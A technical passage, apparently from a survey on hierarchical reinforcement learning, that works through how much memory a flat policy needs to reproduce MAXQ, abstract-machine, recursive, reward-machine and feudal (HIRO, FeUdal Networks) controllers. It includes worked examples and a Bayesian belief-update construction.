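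Both taxis are in the same square with the same fuel, passenger and destination, so no Markov policy can copy both. The state already includes the current fuel level, but copying both taxis also requires the fuel level from when Root last made a choice.

One bit recording whether Refuel is running is enough, because the controller can infer from the passenger's position whether the alternative is Get or Put. The threshold of 8 applies only when Root chooses a subtask, so a flat policy that tested it at every step would turn the first taxi around after one square.

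### Abstract machines

A MAXQ subtask has no internal state, so its behavior depends only on its parameters and the environment state, not on how long it has been running. Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines (1998) drop this restriction. Each machine is a finite-state controller that can act, call another machine or return. It can also contain *choice states*, where the programmer lists several options and a learning algorithm chooses among them.

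The flat controller must then store each unfinished machine's name and the current position inside it. Dietterich writes $m$ for this information and $s$ for the environment's state. Once learning has fixed the choices, the pair $(s,m)$ determines the next primitive action. Parr's learning algorithm turns the hierarchy into a new decision problem whose states are only the pairs at which a machine has a choice to make.

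Parr tested the method in a large maze of hallways and intersections, built from blocks of 12 by 12 squares with obstacles. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1. One machine, *MBack*, gets the agent away from an obstacle by attempting one step backwards and then five steps sideways. Because moves can slip or run into walls, the agent's square isn't enough to determine how many of the six attempts it has made. The flat controller therefore needs six memory values to count them.

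Dietterich could not copy *MBack* exactly when he rebuilt this hierarchy in MAXQ, because a MAXQ subtask must end due to a change in the world, not after a count such as "six attempts". His replacement ends once the agent has moved at least one square back and three squares sideways, or has run into walls that prevent this. It receives the coordinates of its starting square as parameters so that it can measure the distance. These parameters are stored on the stack and act as memory, with up to 144 possible values in a single block. Although the subtask has no internal state, its flat controller may therefore need more memory than the machine that the subtask replaced.

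The two systems also differ in how much of the stack a learned decision can depend on. A MAXQ subtask's policy depends on the state and the subtask's own parameters, but not on its caller. If two callers use the same subtask to leave a room, one to reach a goal behind the upper door and the other to reach a goal behind the lower door, MAXQ uses the same route for both unless they pass the goal as a parameter. In Parr's flattened problem the caller is part of $m$, so the learned routes can differ. However, the learner can no longer solve the room once and reuse the solution for every caller.

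### Unbounded recursion

Because the task graph has no cycles, no subtask can appear twice on the MAXQ stack, and subtasks that appear together always appear in the same order. The set of subtasks on a stack therefore determines the stack, so with $n$ subtasks there are at most $2^n$ stacks. If the parameters take finitely many values, the flat controller has finite memory. The same holds for abstract machines with finitely many internal states, as long as no machine can call itself, directly or through others.

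Recursion removes this bound. For example, suppose a lamp is initially off, and the action *push* turns it on with probability 1/2, after which it stays on. The agent observes only whether the lamp is on. A recursive subroutine executes *push*, calls itself if the lamp is still off, then executes *pull* and returns. The main program calls this subroutine once and then executes *stop*. If the lamp comes on after $n$ pushes, the agent must pull $n$ times before it stops, because each of the $n$ unfinished calls still has one pull to make.

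No finite-state controller can reproduce this behaviour. When the lamp comes on, the controller's memory must guarantee exactly $n$ pulls, so each value of $n$ needs a different memory value. A controller with $k$ memory values can therefore be right for at most $k$ values of $n$, but every $n$ can occur, with probability $2^{-n}$.

The failure can still be very rare. A four-bit counter handles every case up to $n=15$ and fails only when the lamp takes longer, which happens in one episode out of 32,768. Discounting makes deep recursion matter even less for the return. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the return. A flat policy with finite memory can therefore closely approximate a policy with unbounded recursion, even though it cannot copy it exactly.

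Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, study recursion in the environment rather than in the agent's policy. Their recursive Markov decision process is a finite collection of decision processes that can call one another and themselves. Its full state is the current position and the stack of pending calls, so a finite description can represent infinitely many states.

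In one of their examples, a service routine can interrupt a computing task, and the routine can itself be interrupted with probability 0.3. Each interruption of the routine causes two more runs of it. If the agent never raises the routine's priority, the expected number of runs is $1/(1-0.6)=2.5$, but the stack's depth has no limit. In another example, a robot gains one unit of charge per time step at a charging station and loses one with each action. If the battery has no maximum charge, no finite-state monitor can check that it never runs empty, but a stack can represent the charge by its length.

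### What an optimal policy needs from the stack

An exact copy of a hierarchical policy needs whatever parts of the stack that policy's later actions depend on, but an optimal policy may need less. Hahn and colleagues prove that if every component has a single exit, some optimal policy ignores the stack when it chooses actions. Every way of completing the component leads to the same exit, so the value of what follows is the same, and the agent can collect as much reward as possible before it leaves.

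Dietterich noted that solving each MAXQ subtask separately can produce a poor overall policy if a subtask has several terminal states. For example, a policy for leaving a room may take the nearest door even when the route from there is long. He notes that the problem does not arise when a subtask has only one terminal state.

The theorem concerns undiscounted total reward and assumes every policy finishes in finite expected time. With discounting, the argument fails because it matters when the agent leaves a subtask as well as which exit it takes. Suppose an agent can leave a subtask now or stay one more step for a reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. If the rest of the task is worth 5, staying gives $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ and is better. If the rest is worth 20, staying gives 19 and is worse. The best choice inside the subtask therefore depends on the caller. Hahn and colleagues model discounting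 as a fixed chance of stopping at every step. They represent this stopping with a special exit added to each component, so a component with one exit becomes a component with two.

When components have several exits, a list of numbers can replace the stack. Each number gives the expected reward after leaving the current component through one of its exits. Two stacks with the same numbers have the same optimal behaviour, even if they contain different calls. Only the differences between the numbers affect the choice, so a component with two exits needs only one number, the difference between the two rewards. The list doesn't grow as the stack deepens, but its numbers can take infinitely many values. Even with this summary, no algorithm can decide for every process with such components whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward.

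These results don't show that a flattened MAXQ controller can discard its stack, because in a recursive decision process the environment keeps the stack and carries out the returns, whereas in MAXQ the controller has to do both.

Hahn and colleagues also compared their learning algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, with ordinary Q-learning, which treated calls and returns as normal transitions. They tested both on the interrupted computing task, an infinitely deep cave, and a grid where the agent had to reach a goal with a sequence of actions that reads the same forward and backward. In all three, only Recursive Q-learning converged to an optimal policy.

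A learner may need the call stack even when the finished policy does not, as in the cave example. Each component of the cave has one exit, so the theorem guarantees an optimal policy that ignores the stack, but ordinary Q-learning failed to find it. The difficulty was in learning the values, because the stack determines where control goes when a component exits, and an algorithm without access to the stack mixes together exits that lead to different places.

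### Why the flat controller can be exponentially large

Suppose a program has $h$ levels above a bottom routine that executes one primitive action. Each level calls the one below it twice and returns. Calling the top level therefore executes $2^h$ primitive actions, but the program needs only $2h+1$ instructions.

If we run this program in the loop-and-stop environment, with *loop* as the bottom action and a final *stop*, the agent loops $2^h$ times and then stops. The environment has only one state, so the controller must count the loops in its memory. It needs a different memory value for each loop and one more for *stop*. If it used the same value twice, it could repeat the steps in between and loop too many times. With $h=20$, the 41 instructions for the calls and the loop become 1,048,577 memory values.

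The stack stores the same information compactly. At each level it uses one bit to record whether the first or the second call is in progress. With $h=3$, the stack works as a binary counter that numbers the eight loops from 000 to 111. Even with $h=20$, the flat controller needs only 21 bits of memory, including the value for *stop*. The controller grows exponentially if we write it as a table with one row per memory value. A program that updates the stack once per time step is also a flat policy, and it stays small.

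MAXQ subtasks have no internal position, so MAXQ can't express this particular program unless the environment or a parameter distinguishes the first call from the second. But a small MAXQ graph can still have many possible stacks. With six levels of four subtasks each, where every subtask can call any subtask on the next level, a full stack can take $4^6=4096$ forms, although the graph has only 24 subtasks. Identifying the stack takes 12 bits.

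Hahn and colleagues prove a similar result for environments. In their construction, the lowest component ends after one correct action. Each higher component requires one correct action and then calls the component below it twice. With $n$ components, the agent must choose the correct action $2^n-1$ times in a row, and any ordinary finite decision process that expresses this environment has at least $2^n-1$ states, which is 1,023 for ten components. The growth comes from writing out a shared component again for every context that calls it. It doesn't depend on rewards or probabilities, since the proof is adapted from a 1999 result by Alur, Kannan and Yannakakis on hierarchical state machines without randomness.

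### Hierarchies of reward machines

The same question arises for reward machines, which are finite-state machines that track an agent's progress through a task. A reward machine changes state in response to events, such as the agent reaching a workbench, and issues the reward. An agent that chooses actions based on both the environment's state and the machine's state uses the machine as memory. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) allow these machines to call one another but exclude recursion. Their call stack records the state each caller will return to.

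They prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, meaning one that accepts the same sequences of events as successes and rejects the same sequences as failures. The agent therefore faces the same task, although it may not choose the same actions. They also show that the number of states and transitions in the flat machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy, which is the largest number of nested calls. Their example reuses the same machines many times. They prove this growth only for the flat machine that their construction produces, whereas the lower bound for recursive environments applies to every flat version.

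The experiments compare how long it takes to learn a hierarchical and a flat machine from observed events. In a grid world based on crafting, the agent had to make a bucket and then fill it with milk. The method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learned the hierarchical machine in 1.5 seconds on average, using a machine for making buckets that it had already learned, and took 3.2 seconds to learn a flat machine. Three other methods for flat machines, JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM, took 17.1, 325.6 and 347.5 seconds.

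For harder crafting tasks, the method learned hierarchical machines in at most a few minutes, while learning an informative flat machine was infeasible. In another environment, an agent must touch moving balls in a given order of colours. On two tasks there, every flat learner exceeded the two-hour limit, while the hierarchical learner needed a few seconds.

Exponential size explains only part of this. The flat machine for the milk task has only four states. Making a book, one of the harder tasks, requires paper and leather in either order, each taking two events, and then one more event. A flat machine with a path for each order needs no more than nine states, while the three machines in the hierarchy have eleven in total, excluding the trivial machine that ends every chain of calls. The flat version is still harder to learn because the learner must find all its transitions at once, and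 methods that look for the smallest machine slow down sharply as the number of states grows. The hierarchical learner can start with finished machines for paper and leather.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also gave agents hand-written machines and compared how fast they learned to act. Agents with hierarchical machines learned about as fast as those with flat machines on the milk task, but faster on the hardest tasks, where rewards are rare. The advantage shrank when rewards were easier to reach or when no choice could make the task fail. Like the experiments with options, these tests concern learning rather than finished controllers.

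### Stored values in the Taxi task

The size of a controller is also easy to confuse with the number of values that a learning algorithm stores. In the Taxi task, flat Q-learning stores one value for each of the 500 states and 6 primitive actions, 3,000 in all. MAXQ can manage with 632. It is tempting to credit the hierarchy with the saving, but without further simplification MAXQ stores 14,000 values:

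| Part of the hierarchy | Values without state abstraction | Values with state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate, four moves and four targets | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get and Put, two choices each | 2,000 | 208 |
| Root, two choices | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

The saving comes from state abstraction, which leaves out the parts of the state that don't matter to a subtask. Navigate depends only on the taxi's square and the target, so its four moves take $4\times25\times4=400$ values. Each move always earns a reward of $-1$, so one value per direction is enough. After Get, the taxi is always at the passenger's original location, so the total reward for the rest of the trip depends only on that location and the destination, which have 16 combinations.

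The hierarchy makes these simplifications possible by splitting the value of an action into parts. In the ten-step trip above, MAXQ computes the starting state's value of 10 as the sum of $-1$ for the first move, 0 for the rest of the drive to R, $-1$ for the pickup and 12 for the delivery. Each part depends on only a few features of the state. Flat Q-learning stores the sum, which depends on the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination.

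The comparison gives different results in other tasks. Dietterich examined a 10-by-10 maze with a random goal, in which the agent navigates through a set of landmarks. Flat Q-learning needs 40,000 values for this maze, while MAXQ needs 12,760 without state abstraction and 12,361 with the abstractions that are safe when moves can fail. Most of this saving comes from the landmarks, because the agent needs detailed routes only to nearby places. In Parr's maze, almost everything in the state is relevant, and MAXQ needed 52,043 values where flat Q-learning needs fewer than 16,704. Parr reported only 4,300 for his own method, which flattens the hierarchy but stores values only where a machine has a choice to make.

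MAXQ can learn faster than flat Q-learning even when it stores more values. In Parr's maze, it stored more than three times as many values but learned about ten times faster. In the Taxi task with the changing destination, MAXQ with state abstraction reached the best hierarchical performance after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as flat Q-learning needed to reach the same level. Without abstraction, MAXQ converged more slowly than flat Q-learning.

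A finished policy needs to store only actions, not values. For the basic Taxi task, a flat table has 500 entries, one per state. The hierarchical policy has a 100-entry table for Navigate, with one entry for each combination of square and target, and a few short rules for the other subtasks. Flattening copies each Navigate entry five times, except at the target, where the taxi picks up or puts down the passenger. Four copies are for a passenger waiting at the target, one for each possible destination, and the fifth is for a passenger in the taxi whose destination is the target.

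Adding fuel widens the gap in table size. If the tank has fifteen possible levels, there are 7,500 states, and the extra bit for Refuel brings the flat table to as many as 15,000 entries. Navigate's table grows only to 125 entries, because the filling station is its one new target, the fifth, and the route to a square doesn't depend on the fuel. A flat program can also use this small table if, at every step, it works out the target from the state and the stored bit and then looks up the move.

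## Why flattened feudal policies must carry the current goal

In the Taxi task with the changing destination, the flat controller had to remember only one part of the stack, the target of the current drive. Feudal systems pass such targets from level to level. In the simplest case, which the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes, a manager maps states to commands, and a worker maps each pair of command and state to a primitive action. The flat policy must remember the current command and, in many designs, how long it has left to run.

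### Pending commands in a maze

Dayan and Hinton call rewarding sub-managers only for obedience *reward hiding*. Like MAXQ's pseudo-rewards, it matters only during learning. A second rule, *information hiding*, also affects the finished controller because it limits which stored commands can influence which choices. A sub-manager has no access to the command its manager received, and the manager has no access to the choices made below it.

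The test was a maze repeatedly divided into quarters, down to single squares. An 8-by-8 maze has 4 large areas, 16 small areas and 64 squares. A command is either to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or to search for the goal inside the current one. The top manager issues a command about the large areas, the manager of the current large area issues one about the small areas, and the manager of the current small area picks a move. Each choice depends on the command from above and on the agent's location at the next finer level. A manager regains control only when the agent's location changes at that level or a time limit runs out.

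Suppose the top manager commands "south", and the next manager down responds with "east". After moving one square, the agent is still in the same small area, so both commands are still pending. The flat controller must store both, because "east" directly affects the next move and "south" affects the command that will replace "east".

An 8-by-8 maze has at most $5\times5=25$ combinations of pending commands, which fit into five bits. A 32-by-32 maze divided in the same way has two more levels and up to 625 combinations, which need ten bits. The time limits also require a counter.

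The flat policy needs this memory because the managers choose randomly, favoring commands with higher estimated value. If each manager always made the same choice in the same situation, the current square would determine every pending command. The top command would depend only on the large area, and the next command only on the small area and the top command. Apart from time limits, the flat policy would then be Markov.

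Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary Q-learning in a 32-by-32 maze. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible commands, such as searching for the goal in the wrong area. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and the same happened after they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method, so the comparison is rough. The finished policy also had flaws that an exact flat copy would reproduce. In one square, for example, it moved north although south was better, because of how the maze was divided.

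### How HIRO sets and updates a goal

In the maze, the agent's location determines when a command ends. HIRO, a system that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, developed for simulated robots, uses a clock instead. Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state $s_t$ and picks a goal $g_t$, which is a desired *change* in the robot's position and posture. The target is therefore $s_t+g_t$. (Only the coordinates that describe position and posture enter these sums.)

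As the robot moves, the remaining change differs from the original one. At each step between the manager's decisions, HIRO updates the goal with the formula

$$g_{t+1}=s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}.$$

The relative goal $g_t$ is updated so that $s_{t+1}+g_{t+1}=s_t+g_t$, which keeps the target, $s_t+g_t$, fixed as the state changes. If the manager sets a goal 8 metres forward and the robot covers 3, the goal becomes 5 metres forward. The worker receives the current state and relative goal, and its reward is higher the closer the next state is to the target.

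The flat policy can store the target $y$ itself, which doesn't change between decisions, together with the number $n$ of steps until the next one. It starts with $n=0$ and does the following at every step:

1. If $n=0$, draw a goal $g$ from the manager's policy for the current state $s$, store $y=s+g$, and set $n=c$.
2. Draw a primitive action from the worker's policy for the state $s$ and the goal $y-s$, and execute it.
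3. Reduce $n$ by one.

The induction that proved trajectory equivalence for options also works here, with the pair $(y,n)$ in place of the option's name and probability densities where goals or actions are continuous. The clock is necessary even though the worker does not take it as input, because it determines when the target changes. A controller that drew a new goal at every step would need neither the clock nor the stored goal, but it would generally behave differently.

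The clock may already be part of the state. In HIRO's experiments, the observation included the current time step, from which the controller can compute $n$ if it knows $c$, so only the target needs to be stored. Nachum and colleagues give no value for $c$. The 10-step interval in their paper is how often they trained the manager's network.

A four-legged robot controlled by HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts, got past a movable block in 92%, and used a block to cross a chasm in 66%. A single policy trained without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks. As with the experiments on options, this result is about training, because the controller compiled from the trained HIRO agent is also flat and would succeed exactly as often as the original.

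HIRO's training also includes a correction that the compiled controller doesn't need, because the worker stops changing once training ends. While the worker is still changing, an old goal may no longer lead to the actions it once produced. When the manager learns from old experience, HIRO therefore compares ten candidate goals and replaces the recorded one with whichever makes the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

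### A cart on a line

A one-dimensional example shows why the target is necessary. A cart can move any distance along a line. Every three steps, the manager aims for the mirror image of the cart's position $x$ about the point 4, so the target is $8-x$ and the relative goal is $8-2x$. At each step, the worker moves the cart half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the cart moves as follows:

| Step | Position | Steps until next goal | Target | Relative goal | Move |
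|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | −6 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 3 | 6.25 | 4.5 | +2.25 |

The cart is at position 4 at steps 1 and 4, but it moves right at step 1 and left at step 4. No Markov policy can reproduce this. The clock matters at step 3, where the cart would have continued to 7.5 under the old target.

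Adding the time to the state would not remove the need for memory if the starting position can vary. The midpoint between $x$ and $8-x$ is always 4, so every cart is at 4 after one step. A cart that started at 0 must then move by 2, while one that started at 1 must move by 1.5, even though both have the same position and time.

### Storing the last decision state instead of the goal

The manager in this example is deterministic, so the controller can store the position at the last decision instead of the target. At steps 3 to 5, it would store 7 and compute the target $8-7=1$ when needed. In general, if a deterministic manager $\mu$ made its last decision in state $s_\tau$, the target is $s_\tau+\mu(s_\tau)$. The flat policy can store $s_\tau$ and the clock and rerun the manager's network at every step.

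This replaces a goal with a fact about the past. The policy is still exact, but still not Markov. It may need more memory, because a state can have more coordinates than a goal. For example, HIRO's goals cover position and posture, while its states also include velocities.

The replacement fails if the manager chooses goals at random, because the same state can then lead to different goals. HIRO's trained manager is deterministic, but Nachum and colleagues added random noise to its goals during training to make the agent explore. To copy the agent with this noise, the flat policy must store the goal with the noise included.

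### Goal and clock as part of the state

If there are finitely many goals, a flat controller needs only finite memory for the goal and clock. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the low-level state of a two-level feudal system as the environment state, the current goal and the number of steps since the last high-level decision. With $K$ goals and a decision every $T$ steps, a flat controller needs at most $KT$ memory values. If any square of a 32-by-32 maze can be a goal and the manager decides every 10 steps, that is 10,240 values, which fit in 14 bits.

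Manenti and Iannelli use this state to prove that Q-learning can converge when both levels learn at once, even though each level's dynamics depend on the other level's policy. They also contrast their fixed interval with earlier work that assumed a constant chance of a new goal at each step. That assumption removes the need for a clock, as it does for options.

### What FeUdal Networks must remember

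Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a manager and a worker from neural networks and tested them on Atari games and 3D mazes. Their manager emits a new goal at *every* step, but the flat policy still needs memory, because the worker acts on a combination of recent goals. One time step works as follows:

1. A network shared by both modules turns the observation into a list of features $z_t$.
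2. The manager maps $z_t$ to a point $s_t$ in a state space that it has learned. From this point and its own internal state, it computes a goal $g_t$, a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which $s_t$ should move over the next $c$ steps.
3. The system adds up the recent goals and reduces the sum to 16 numbers with a linear map $\phi$:

$$w_t=\phi\Big(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t}g_i\Big).$$

4. The worker computes 16 numbers for each primitive action from $z_t$ and its own internal state. It multiplies these by the corresponding numbers in $w_t$ and adds up the products to get a score for each action. A standard function (softmax) then turns the scores into probabilities.

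Vezhnevets and colleagues set $c=10$. Their formula sums eleven goals, the current one and the ten before it, but they describe it as summing the last $c$ goals, which would be ten.

By the formula, each goal influences eleven actions. If the manager has output "east" for at least ten steps and switches to "north", the first sum after the switch contains ten vectors pointing east and one pointing north, so it points less than six degrees north of east. A worker whose manager has output "north" all along receives a different input, even if the observation, the current goal and both internal states are the same.

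The flat policy must therefore store the ten earlier goals. It can't store only their sum, because it must subtract the oldest goal at each step. Since $\phi$ is linear, the policy can apply $\phi$ to each goal separately and store just 16 numbers per goal, or 160 in all.

The flat controller must also store the recurrent states of both modules. The worker uses an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 256 units. The manager uses an LSTM variant that has ten groups of memory cells and updates only one group at each step. The controller must therefore track which group is next, which it can compute from the time step modulo 10.

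Only part of this memory is due to the hierarchy. A single game screen doesn't show everything that matters, so even a non-hierarchical agent may need to remember earlier observations, and the one in these experiments was also an LSTM. The list of recent goals, however, comes from how the manager communicates with the worker.

The researchers made it hard for the worker to ignore these goals by giving the map $\phi$ no constant term, so the goals can't reduce to a fixed, non-zero input. In the submarine game Seaquest, they recorded goals from normal play and then held one constant for a whole episode. Different goals produced different behaviour, and with one the submarine swam up for air. A flat copy that dropped the goals would lose these differences.

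Unlike Dayan and Hinton, Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the worker the environment's reward as well as a reward for following goals. A version with only the goal-following reward did worse. In another test, they kept the same network but removed the goal-following reward and trained the manager through the worker's errors. This version also did significantly worse, although it could express the same policies.

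The length of the goal list also depends on how long a time step is. The agents normally repeated each action four times. When Vezhnevets and colleagues transferred them to a version without repetition, they increased $c$ from 10 to 40. By the formula, a flat policy must then keep 40 earlier goals to cover the same amount of game time.

### Continuous goals and rounding

Options come from a finite set, so a fixed number of bits can identify any of them. Goals in HIRO and FeUdal Networks are vectors of real numbers, so no fixed number of bits can distinguish them all.

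The cart example shows that this can make an exact finite-memory copy impossible. Suppose the cart starts at a random point $x_0$ between 0 and 8. After one step it is at 4, and its next move must be $(4-x_0)/2$, which is different for every starting position. A controller with $K$ memory values can make the right move with certainty for at most $K$ of the infinitely many starting positions.

This limit applies to the mathematical policy. A computer running HIRO stores each coordinate with finitely many bits, and a flat program that stores the same bits and does the same arithmetic reproduces its behaviour exactly. Finite memory also suffices if the manager uses only finitely many goals, or if many goals lead to the same behaviour. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) treats a goal as "an identifier to a low-level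 behavior", so two goals that identify the same behaviour can share a memory value.

Otherwise, the controller has to round. Suppose the cart's controller divides the range from 0 to 8 into 1,024 equal intervals and stores only the midpoint of the interval that contains the target. With three clock values, this takes 12 bits. The target is off by at most 1/256. The position error can build up because later goals depend on earlier positions, but each new decision reduces the old error by a quarter, so the cart stays within 0.014 of where it should be.

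This is an excellent copy for most purposes, but it isn't trajectory-equivalent. Measuring positions exactly would reveal a difference after the first move in almost every run.

Noise makes such small differences harder to detect. Suppose the worker adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to each move, and the controller rounds targets just as finely over a range wide enough for all of them. After the same history, the average moves of the two controllers differ by at most 1/512, so the probability of any event concerning the next move differs by less than 0.0008. Over 30 steps these differences add up to at most about 0.023, so no test based on one such run can distinguish the controllers much better than chance. Halving the width of the intervals requires one more bit and halves this bound.

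The effect of limited goals on the return is harder to bound. Nachum and colleagues compare the best manager that uses a given set of goals with the best one that can choose any behaviour lasting $c$ steps. They assume that for each such behaviour, some goal leads to nearly the same distribution over future states. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest weighted average difference in these probabilities and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, their bound on the loss simplifies to

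$$\frac{2\gamma R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c=10$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most about 21, on a scale where two policies can differ by up to 200. This guarantee applies to a manager that chooses the best of the available goals. Rounding an existing manager's goals can do more harm. For example, a small rounding error can move a target across a thin wall into another corridor.

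## Inferring the running option from the history instead of storing it

The flat controllers described so far store something the upper level chose: an option's name, a call stack or a goal. A flat policy can instead use the past states and actions, which carry information about which option is running. If it weighs this information correctly, it reproduces the original behaviour exactly, without ever choosing an option.

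### The belief update

Take a set of Markov options with a Markov policy $\mu$ over them, and let $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$ be the history up to the current state. The *belief* $b_t(o)$ is the probability that the hierarchical controller is running option $o$ at time $t$, given $h_t$. In the starting state it equals $\mu(o\mid s_0)$. From then on, the flat policy repeats three steps:

1. Draw a primitive action with the probabilities
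$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_o b_t(o)\,\pi_o(a\mid s_t).$$
2. Adjust the belief for the action $a_t$ by Bayes' rule, so that options that favour this action gain weight:
$$b_t^{+}(o)=\frac{b_t(o)\,\pi_o(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{o'}b_t(o')\,\pi_{o'}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$
3. On arrival in $s_{t+1}$, allow for termination and a new choice:
$$b_{t+1}(o')=\big(1-\beta_{o'}(s_{t+1})\big)\,b_t^{+}(o')+\mu(o'\mid s_{t+1})\sum_o\beta_o(s_{t+1})\,b_t^{+}(o).$$

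In step 3, the first term is the probability that $o'$ was running and continues. The second is the probability that some option ends and $\mu$ picks $o'$ next. The environment's transition probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the same whichever option is running, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and the flat policy needs no model of the environment.

The random version of the shuttle, whose options sometimes end in M, illustrates all three steps. In A, the belief in "to B" is 1. The shuttle moves right, and in M the belief falls to 0.9, the probability of keeping that label there, so the policy moves right again with probability 0.9. If it does, the belief returns to 1 before the shuttle arrives in B, since only "to B" moves right in M. If it moves left, the belief drops to 0. The controller with a stored label draws a label in M and then acts on it, whereas the belief policy draws only the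 action and then infers the label from it.

Statisticians use the same calculation to track the state of a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unobserved state changes at random and influences what one observes. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, models options as such hidden states to learn them. A learner with a complete recording can also use later actions to judge which option was running earlier, which a policy cannot do while it is acting.

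### Proof that the behaviour is the same

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given everything before it. The environment supplies the factors for the states, so two controllers can differ only in the action probabilities $\Pr(a_t\mid h_t)$. For the hierarchical controller, summing over the options that might be running gives

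$$\Pr(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_o\Pr(o_t=o\mid h_t)\,\pi_o(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The belief is correct at the start, and if it is correct at one time step, steps 2 and 3 compute $\Pr(o_t=o\mid h_t)$ exactly at the next. By induction, the belief is always correct, so the sum equals the flat policy's action probability from step 1. Every factor is therefore the same for both controllers, which makes them trajectory-equivalent.

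The same proof covers call stacks, with the stack in place of $o$, and feudal goals, with the pair of goal and clock in place of $o$. If goals are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. In every case, the upper level must choose using only information that the flat policy also has.

### The exact condition for a Markov policy

The belief policy also settles when a flat policy needs no memory at all. Call a history reachable if the hierarchical controller produces it with positive probability, and write $b_h$ for the belief after history $h$. A trajectory-equivalent Markov policy exists if and only if, for every state $s$ and any two reachable histories $h$ and $h'$ that end in $s$,

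$$\sum_o b_h(o)\,\pi_o(a\mid s)=\sum_o b_{h'}(o)\,\pi_o(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

If the condition holds, we can define $\pi(a\mid s)$ as the common value, and by the chain rule this Markov policy gives every sequence the same probability as the hierarchical policy does. Conversely, suppose some Markov policy $\pi$ is trajectory-equivalent. After a reachable history $h$ ending in $s$, the probability of action $a$ is the probability of $h$ followed by $a$, divided by the probability of $h$. Trajectory equivalence fixes both probabilities, so the mixtures on the left and right must both equal $\pi(a\mid s)$.

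The condition compares mixtures of actions, not beliefs. On the circular track, where both options move clockwise, two histories can lead to opposite beliefs about the shuttle's destination and still give the same action. In the corridor with the coin toss at the front door, the two options remain equally likely until the end, whatever the history. On the straight track, the condition fails in M because a shuttle that came from A moves right with probability 1, while one that came from B does so with probability 0.

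A policy can forget the difference between two histories that end in the same state, and store the same memory value for both, if they lead to the same action probabilities now and after every possible continuation. The belief is always sufficient memory, but it may contain more information than necessary, as it does on the circular track.

Whether an exact Markov copy exists can depend on the environment, because only reachable histories count. If every episode ended in B, the shuttle would never come back through M, and "move right" would be an exact Markov copy. If the episode continued after B, "move right" would no longer be exact, but the belief policy would not be affected, because its update does not involve the environment's dynamics.

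### Two options and one state

Suppose the environment has one state and two actions, *left* and *right*. Two options never end. One goes left with probability 0.8, the other goes right with probability 0.8, and $\mu$ picks either with probability 1/2 at the start. The belief policy then behaves as follows:

| Actions so far | Belief in the left option | Probability of left next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
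| left | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| left, left | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| left, left, left | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| left, left, right | 0.8 | 0.68 |

After two left actions, for example, the belief is $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.941$, and the next action is left with probability $0.941\times0.8+0.059\times0.2=0.765$. Three left actions in a row have probability $0.5\times0.68\times0.765=0.26$. The hierarchical controller also gives $0.5\times0.8^3+0.5\times0.2^3=0.26$. A Markov policy that treats the two directions alike, as the original does on average, gives only 0.125.

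Each left action multiplies the odds on the left option by 4, and each right action divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on $k$, the number of left actions minus the number of right actions, and equals $4^k/(4^k+1)$. Since $k$ can be any integer and each value gives a different action probability, a policy that updates its memory deterministically needs infinitely many memory states. A controller that stores the option label needs one bit. It chooses the option at random once and keeps it, whereas the belief policy stores no option, and its actions come to favor one direction only as the history accumulates.

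In practice, a few memory values are enough because the belief soon gets close to 0 or 1. At $k=10$, the probability of going left is within one millionth of 0.8.

### Forced actions

Trajectory equivalence concerns only the actions a controller picks itself. If someone else takes over for a while, two trajectory-equivalent controllers can react differently.

Suppose the stored label is the left option and an operator forces two right actions at the start. The stored label doesn't change, so the next action is left with probability 0.8. The belief policy has the same two right actions in its history, so its belief in the left option falls from 0.5 to 0.059, and it goes left next with probability 0.235.

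From this point on, the belief policy behaves exactly like a hierarchical controller that picked the option that favors going right with probability 0.941, so in 16 runs out of 17 it ends up going right about 80% of the time. Controllers with stored labels still end up going left in half of their runs, just as they would have without the operator's intervention.

Skipping step 2 for forced actions fixes this. The belief then stays at 0.5, and the flat policy again matches the average behaviour of the controller with a stored label, as long as the operator did not look at the label before deciding what to force. This requires a record of who picked each action. Disturbances to the environment do not cause the same problem. If a robot chooses *left* and wind pushes it to the right, the history still contains *left*, and the update uses that.

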